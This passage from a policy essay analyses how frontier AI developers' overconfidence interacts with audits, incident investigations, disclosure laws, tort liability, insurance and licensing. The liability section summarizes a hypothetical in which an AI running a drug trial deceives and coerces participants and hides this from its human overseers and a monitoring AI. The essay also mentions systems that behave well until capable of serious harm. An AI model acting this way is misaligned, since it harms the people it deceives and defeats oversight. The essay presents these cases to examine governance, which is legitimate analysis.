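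Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who could measure smoke with an instrument, even an honest AI auditor would have to rely on judgment to assess whether a model would escape human control. That auditor may also share the company's mistakes if both come from the same small research community. The firm that acted as independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case failed to catch the faults in it.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its Risk Reports once its models can automate AI research. In April 2026, the company changed the policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request a review earlier and must approve the reviewer. This is better than letting the managers who want to release a model choose the reviewer, but the company still proposes the candidates.

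The METR investigation of OpenAI shows how much the terms of access matter. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' account of those terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, focusing on a week that OpenAI defined as the incident period. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

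A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access the NTSB gets after a transport accident, by law if necessary. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is more generous. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

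The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every such incident and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Logging minor incidents would also help with the problem of hidden caution, since the log could record false alarms as well as real ones.

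### Forecasts that someone scores

A developer could also publish predictions before running its tests and let someone else score them afterwards. Suppose a company tests 20 different barriers around its models and gives each a 5% chance of failing, so it expects one failure. If that estimate is right and the failures are independent, four or more barriers will fail only 1.6% of the time. If the true chance is 20%, four or more will fail 59% of the time. One round of scored forecasts could therefore provide good evidence of overconfidence, which the incidents of 2026 can't provide without forecasts.

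Outsiders would also learn if a company had been too pessimistic, without anyone having to release a dangerous model. They would see, for example, that it gave each barrier a 50% chance of failing but only one failed.

Scoring forecasts works well for some professionals. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler reported that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained close to 70% of the time. These forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and they gain nothing from predicting sunshine. But founders stayed overconfident when researchers showed them their own errors or the results of similar projects. The score should therefore probably go to a board or regulator who can act on it, as well as to the forecaster.

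Frontier developers don't appear to publish such forecasts routinely. Anthropic sets public safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met its goals of launching some ambitious research projects and writing an internal report. A company can complete tasks like these by working hard, so completing them is little evidence that it predicts danger accurately.

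Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the outcome, but a developer that is repeatedly surprised by small failures has less reason to trust its judgment about large ones.

### Staff who object and staff who leave

Employees often notice a danger before outsiders can, and Bénabou's model suggests that protecting dissenters helps to prevent shared denial. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps in this direction. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation toward staff who report breaches of its safety rules, and expanded it in early 2026 so that employees could raise a possible breach informally. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and its Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree.

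The right to object is not enough if managers can ignore objections or fire the people who raise them, as Rush did at OceanGate. The night before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions.

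Some employees have decided that objecting from inside is no longer worthwhile. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson had unusually good access to the evidence, so his verdict deserves some weight, though neither a person who leaves in protest nor the company is a neutral judge.

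In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to quit. Departures can warn the public, as Coxon's did, and they deprive a company of skilled people. If the safety staff can't stop a dangerous release, their presence may mainly reassure customers and lawmakers.

However, resignations also remove the most cautious employees. Suppose a company's employees put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and everyone whose estimate is above 30% resigns. The average falls only to about 17%, so a survey of the remaining staff would look much the same, but the company has lost the sixth of its employees who were most likely to object to a release. The winner's curse applies here too, because the more optimistic employees are left to make the decision.

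Whether a worried employee should leave therefore depends on how much influence they have. Someone who can delay a launch probably does more good by staying than someone whose warnings nobody reads. Employees may also misjudge their influence, since people with well-paid jobs like to think they are making a difference there.

### The case for letting developers judge

Developers know their own systems better than anyone else. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the law requires a risk assessment, the company does the work itself, because only it can assess and manage the risks of its own systems. An outsider who spends six days in the building will miss things the staff see every day. OpenAI's internal trial of its long-running model exposed failures that formal tests had missed, and its monitors detected the September breach within minutes. A government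 inspector would probably not have found either as quickly.

Rules written by outsiders could also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, and at least three of the revisions changed or clarified its danger thresholds. If a legislature had turned the 2023 version into law, companies might now be testing for the wrong dangers. Voluntary frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI.

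Developers' knowledge of their own systems is a good reason to have them collect the evidence, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether it is good enough, because knowledge doesn't remove the wish for a particular answer. Mortgage specialists knew far more about mortgages than other financial analysts, but still did worse with their own homes.

The companies partly agree. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. OpenAI also plans to develop industry-led standards with other companies, "with or without government support."

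A developer can sincerely support outside review and still expect its models to pass easily. That support will only be really tested when a government, auditor or insurer refuses to approve a model the developer thinks is safe.

### What the law takes out of a company's hands

New York, California and Illinois have passed laws that limit self-regulation by large frontier developers. The facts below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for the first two states and from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois.

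| Law | Takes effect | What the company may no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Whether to publish a safety framework, whether to report serious incidents (within 15 days), and whether to punish whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Whether to publish a safety framework, and whether to report serious incidents (within 72 hours) |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Whether to have an independent audit every year |

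California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But each developer sets its own thresholds for when a model poses such a risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law and with European rules, and chose the risk tiers it uses. New York's law also relies on developers to write their own frameworks. An overconfident company could therefore publish thresholds that are too high and follow them exactly without breaking the law.

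Disclosure can still change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, after they had to start reporting them. However, those companies could measure their emissions, and a company can't disclose a danger it hasn't noticed.

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15% misalignment. The sample left out several leading developers because they weren't publicly listed, so the findings are of little use for judging the companies whose staff talk most about extinction. A company may also understand a risk well and prefer not to mention it.

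Mandatory incident reports could be more useful for detecting bias because regulators could compare what a company predicted in its framework with what happened. The reports would still leave out releases that a company delayed for no good reason.

Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires a yearly outside audit of the company. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. It will also depend on what the auditor may question. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would approve the company in the invented example, which ran every test and applied every safeguard but underestimated the risk fiftyfold.

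## Liability and insurance when the developer misjudges the probability

Unlike an audit, liability law lets developers use their knowledge of their own systems to choose precautions, and makes them pay for the harm they do to others. But a developer deciding how much to spend on safety weighs the damages by its own estimate of the chance that it will have to pay them.

### A low estimate works like a discount

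Suppose a firm spends *x* billion dollars on care, which means anything that makes a catastrophe less likely. The chance of a catastrophe is then

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀e^(−*x*/*k*)

where *p*₀ is the chance without any care and *k* measures how expensive safety is. If *k* is 1, each extra $1 billion removes 63% of the remaining risk. After a catastrophe, the firm pays damages of *L* billion dollars. It perceives only a share *b* of the true probability, so *b* is 1 for an unbiased firm and 0.25 for a firm that thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size. The firm chooses *x* to minimize the total cost it expects:

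*x* + *b* × *p*(*x*) × *L*

One more dollar of care lowers the damages the firm expects to pay by *b* × *p*(*x*) × *L*/*k* dollars. The firm keeps spending until that saving has fallen to one dollar, which leaves a risk of

*p*(*x*) = *k*/(*bL*)

If this is higher than *p*₀, the firm thinks even the first dollar spent on care would be wasted, so it spends nothing. The table's figures are based on a *p*₀ of 10%, a *k* of 1, and a catastrophe that does $100 billion of harm.

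| Share of the risk the firm perceives | Most it can pay | Spending on care | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% |
| A quarter | $100 billion | $0.9 billion | 4% |
| All | $20 billion | $0.7 billion | 5% |
| A quarter | $20 billion | Nothing | 10% |

A firm that causes $100 billion of harm but can pay only $20 billion would go bankrupt and leave its victims with the other $80 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Liability for harm beyond what it can pay does not affect its incentives.

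Underestimating the risk compounds the problem that bankruptcy limits the damages a firm pays. If a firm thinks a catastrophe is a quarter as likely as it really is, $20 billion in damages deters it only as much as $5 billion would if it judged the probability correctly. Spending a first $1 million on precautions would save the firm $2 million in damages on average, but it expects to save only $500,000, so it doesn't spend the money.

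A firm may also judge the danger correctly but overrate its precautions. Suppose it thinks safety costs half as much as it really does. Facing damages of $100 billion, it would spend $1.5 billion and believe the remaining risk was 0.5% when it was really 2.2%. But if it faced damages of only $10 billion, the same mistake would make it more careful than an unbiased firm, because it would think some precautions were worth buying when the unbiased firm would spend nothing.

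Because *b* and *L* appear in the formula only as a product, a court could cancel the bias by multiplying damages by 1/*b*. A firm that perceived a quarter of the risk would behave like an unbiased one if it faced damages of $400 billion. Nobody has measured *b* for a frontier developer, so the court would have to guess, but in this example guessing too high costs less than guessing too low. Quadrupling damages for a firm that needed no correction would waste about $0.6 billion, mostly on excessive care. Failing to quadruple them for the biased firm would cost society $1.6 billion.

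The multiplier fails if the firm can't pay. The biased firm would take care only if it expected to pay more than $40 billion. If it has only $20 billion in assets, it takes no care, even if the court raises damages from $100 billion to $400 billion.

No court could award damages after human extinction, so the prospect of paying them can't directly deter developers from risking it. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

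A legislature could also threaten executives with prison or the loss of their fortunes. This would not further deter them from risking extinction, which would kill them anyway. It might deter them from risking a disaster they expected to survive, but they would underestimate the expected penalty as they do other damages. An executive who saw a 1% risk when the true risk was 4% would count a $1 billion personal fine as an expected loss of $10 million instead of $40 million.

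### Paying only for carelessness

So far we have assumed that the firm pays for any catastrophe it causes, however careful it was. Lawyers call this strict liability, and American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. In most other cases, people pay for an accident only if they were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that negligence law already covers AI developers, and that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

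Negligence law can partly compensate for a developer's bias. Suppose courts regard $2.3 billion as reasonable care, which is what an unbiased firm would spend. A firm that perceived half the risk would spend only $1.6 billion under strict liability. Under negligence, it would expect to owe another $1 billion in damages if it spent that little, for a total of $2.6 billion, so it would instead spend $2.3 billion and owe nothing. Any firm that perceives at least 37% of the risk would also spend $2.3 billion. A firm that perceives a quarter would still spend only $0.9 billion and risk being held liable.

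This advantage disappears if courts take their standard from the industry. According to Trout, courts in practice compare a company's conduct with its industry's best practices. If every developer perceived a quarter of the risk and spent $0.9 billion, that level of spending might become the standard. The risk would then remain at 4%, and victims would receive nothing.

Weil prefers strict liability partly because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, and if following established practices is enough to protect a developer in court, it has little incentive to find out. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence, mainly because negligence takes more account of an activity's benefits to others than strict liability does.

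However, Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, since a document showing they knew of a risk could help plaintiffs. This is especially harmful if developers are biased, because the investigation they avoid could have corrected their estimates. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought a legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to investigate, or by adopting strict liability for some risks. In his later article, Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules would be enough, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate properly.

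### Charging for accidents that could have been worse

A catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, leaving it unable to pay the full damages. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each suffer a loss of $100,000, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk had an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.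 A large developer could pay $2 billion, but hardly any company could pay the $1 trillion if the catastrophe happened.

Under this scheme, a jury rather than the developer estimates the catastrophic risk, but the developer still has to predict how likely it is to face such a jury. Suppose the expected harm from a catastrophe is $2 billion, and a jury would award that amount if the system's flaws showed up in a small accident. If the chance of such an accident is 10%, an unbiased developer would expect to pay $200 million. A developer that put the chance at 2.5% would expect to pay only $50 million. Courts could make up for the rarity of such accidents by awarding ten times as much, but $20 billion would bankrupt many firms.

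The scheme would also make biased developers pay while they still had time to learn from their mistakes. The overconfident founders in Utah misremembered their forecasting errors. A company would find it harder to forget a $2 billion payment, though it could still blame the jury rather than its own misjudgment.

Weil concedes that existing law is a major obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer that sincerely believed its system was safe may have shown neither. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages that are a high multiple of the ordinary damages, and in his example the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, and legislatures could do it faster.

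A jury might also have little idea whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.002%, a difference that would change the award a hundredfold. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Companies might respond to unpredictable awards by quietly settling every case.

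The scheme also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 suggest that current systems do cause small accidents that can serve as warnings. But a more capable system might behave well until it could do serious harm, and a developer who expected no small accidents would not expect to pay punitive damages.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, for instance by training a system not to lie to patients while leaving its underlying goals unchanged. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes making the award depend heavily on how much preventing that type of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The jury would then have to make another difficult estimate.

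The scheme would not cover some harms. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out something dangerous. No court would hold Meta responsible, even though it had made the race worse. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability alone doesn't solve the shortage of safety research, which benefits many companies besides the one that pays for it.

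### When an insurer estimates the risk

Van der Merwe and colleagues object that the effect of liability depends on how developers themselves perceive the risk. To address this, Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, which would bring in "a more cautious decision-maker." An overconfident developer that might ignore a lawsuit it thinks unlikely would still have to account for a premium it must pay now.

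Suppose the biased firm in the example must insure itself for $20 billion. The insurer judges the risk correctly and charges a premium of $20 billion × *p*(*x*), which falls as the firm takes more care, so the firm's own estimate of the risk no longer matters. The firm spends $0.7 billion on care, as an unbiased firm with $20 billion would. This cuts the risk from 10% to 5% and the premium from $2 billion to $1 billion. The insurance corrects for the bias but not for the firm's lack of money, since nobody will pay for the other $80 billion of harm.

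The result also depends on the insurer's judgment:

| How the insurer sets the premium | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk correctly and rewards care | 5% |
| Doubles the correct estimate to be cautious | 2.5% |
| Halves the correct estimate | 10% |
| Charges the same however careful the firm is | 10% |

In this example, an insurer that is too optimistic by a factor of two therefore achieves nothing, while a very cautious one partly makes up for the uncovered harm. The last row shows moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful because someone else will pay.

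Insurance also depends on developers being liable for the harm they cause. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models — Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) criticizes the idea that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose. If victims can't sue a developer, its liability insurer has no claims to pay and so no reason to charge for the risk.

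### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout argues that overconfident founders will buy too little insurance unless a law requires it. People often underinsure against rare disasters because they round a very small probability down to zero or can't recall a similar event. Managers make these mistakes too, although firms in older industries that have seen disasters tend to do better. In the example, $20 billion of cover costs at least $1 billion at a true risk of 5%. A developer who estimates the risk at 1.25% would value that cover at $250 million. A judgment-proof firm has even less reason to buy, since much of the cover would protect its victims rather than its owners.

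Insurers have more experience with rare disasters than AI developers do. Those that survived have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to stay solvent for a year with 99.5% confidence. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh the moral hazard.

A badly designed law could therefore achieve little. Trout gives the example of a law that requires many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of accidents. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would use captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company), so the developer's own view of the risk would again determine the premium.

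He would instead require the few companies at the frontier to insure against specific catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need around $2 billion of cover or more from a financially strong insurer that it did not own. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for roughly 6% to 10% of the maximum payout per year. He expects the market to fail if the required cover is much above $500 million.

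Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers refused, governments could make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer for them. Either insurer would probably be the only seller of this coverage, so it could invest in safety research without competitors copying the results and undercutting its prices. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members.

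American nuclear plants have both types of insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants, and the results affect premiums. The industry's mutual, founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, requires its customers to join a body that inspects plants and reports on their safety. Three Mile Island already had liability insurance when the accident happened, which Trout takes as a sign that mutuals work better. But plant owners may have supervised one another closely only because they had just seen a disaster, and AI developers may not survive a disaster to learn from it.

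If developers insured each other through a mutual, each would have a reason to be strict with the others, since it would share their losses. But if they all underestimated the danger, they would probably set premiums too low. Requiring the mutual to have a strong credit rating would help only if the rating agency judged AI risk better than the developers did.

Trout puts the commercial limit at about $20 billion for one company. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he emphasized bankruptcy and proposed compulsory insurance, with developers' liability capped well above what they could pay themselves. By 2025 he doubted that bankruptcy was the main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, so they could pay $20 billion. He thought many startups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

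Anthropic has since grown, and its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), but it also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. A company with high revenue can still be unable to raise $20 billion after an accident that drives away its customers.

Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He concludes that competition and overconfidence matter more than bankruptcy. That may be true for losses up to $20 billion, but he chose that figure because insurers could cover it, and AI could do more harm than that. Even the richest developers would struggle to pay for the $1 trillion catastrophe Weil describes.

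Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, also promotes insurance. The company did not fund his 2025 paper, which finds little reason to require anyone to buy what his employer sells, because a market for insuring smaller accidents with AI products already exists. His job still gives him an interest in showing that insurers can judge AI risk well, which critics dispute.

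### What happened with cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of companies that insure against hacking. They argue that these companies have done little to reduce their customers' risk in more than two decades.

Most victims of cyberattacks did not have to report them, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

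Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and feared losing business if they asked for more. They usually based premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so better security saved the customer little. This resembles the last row of the table above, where the firm takes no care because its premium never changes. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provided sometimes kept the details out of written records so that nobody could use them in court. Insurers then couldn't learn which precautions had failed.

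Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives cyber insurers more credit, saying their concerns helped make multi-factor authentication (logging in with a code as well as a password) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which security measures work best. There is even less agreement about what an insurer should require for controlling very capable AI.

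Trout replies that a government agency would lack the same knowledge. He argues that even a crude premium can discourage a company from doing too much of something dangerous. A flat premium of $2 billion would not make a project safer, but it would lead a developer to cancel a project from which it expected only $1.5 billion in profit.

Trout's proposed insurer would also avoid some of the problems of cyber insurance. With only a few customers, it could send engineers to each one, and without competitors it wouldn't lose business by asking awkward questions. But it would still have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Trout concedes that insurers do badly with dangers nobody has thought of. Neither insurers nor governments foresaw the attacks of September 11, 2001, or the long business closures of the Covid pandemic.

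### Insurers that would rather not sell

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. State regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage. Specialist insurers offer cover, but generally no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

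OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance coverage, which is 1.5% of Trout's commercial limit. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Insurers' estimates can therefore have little influence at present on how frontier developers treat catastrophic risk.

Insurers' AI exclusions are weak evidence that they expect a catastrophe. The exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and the insurers worry about lawsuits whose cost they can't predict. An insurer may refuse a risk because it thinks the risk is large, or because it has no idea how large the risk is. A developer could easily assume the insurer just doesn't know, and carry on uninsured.

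If insurance were compulsory, an insurer's refusal to cover a project would stop it. Trout thinks halting AI development this way would accomplish little of value. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest AI losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited nuclear companies' liability and required them to carry insurance. Weil opposes that model for AI because the public would bear the worst losses and developers would have less reason to prevent them. In the deterrence example, a backstop would compensate victims for the other $80 billion of harm but leave the risk at 5%, unless the government charged developers for the extra protection.

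### Rules that don't depend on the developer's estimate

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that, under liability alone, the companies most eager to release models may be those that wrongly consider them safest. They would therefore require all developers of sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions "whatever their own assessment of the attendant risks may be." In the example, requiring the firm to spend $2.3 billion on effective care would reduce the risk to 1%, however biased or poor the firm was.

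The government could fine a firm for skipping a precaution without waiting for a catastrophe. If an inspector had an 80% chance of noticing, a $5 billion fine would cost the firm $4 billion on average, so it would be cheaper to comply. The firm might misjudge its chance of being caught, but regular inspections would soon correct that mistake. California's SB 53, by contrast, limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

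The regulator has to know which precautions to require, and Weil believes that no set of rules could currently make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Imperfect rules can still help. A rule that required only half the right amount of spending would leave a risk of 3.2%, compared with 4% for the biased firm under full liability. But a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary may buy the cheapest precautions that satisfy the inspector, which would hardly reduce the risk.

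Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show a regulator that each model was safe enough before training or releasing it. Even a regulator whose estimates were as unreliable as the developers' could reduce the winner's curse. In the earlier example, there was a 58% chance that at least one of the five developers would release the dangerous model, whereas a single regulator using the same cut-off would have a 16% chance of approving it.

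Regulators can also be too cautious. Weil argues that strict regulation almost entirely stifled American nuclear power, which has proved much safer than coal. The United States has nevertheless moved toward licensing AI. CSIS notes that the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes such measures as a licensing system in practice.

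A tax on activity, for instance on the computing power used in training, would require less judgment from officials. Developers would pay it whatever they thought of the danger. But careful and careless developers would pay the same rate, so the tax would reduce the amount of training without making it safer. Weil notes that a carbon tax works because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly clear, while the danger added by a particular decision at an AI company is not.

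Trout suggests that a government could charge developers a risk-based premium for disasters that no private insurer can cover, including extinction. Nobody could collect on the policy, but the developer would still pay for it in advance. In the example, an accurate premium for the full $100 billion of harm would leave a risk of 1%, even if the firm was biased and had only $20 billion. If the government underestimated the risk by half, the remaining risk would be 2%.

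The price of insuring against extinction would be impossibly high. At the official value of life, each percentage point of risk amounts to $800 trillion in expected harm, so a $1 billion premium would cover a risk of only about 1 in 80 million. No frontier developer could show that its work was that safe. A government that wanted development to continue would have to charge far less than the expected harm, or use licences to decide openly how much risk to allow.
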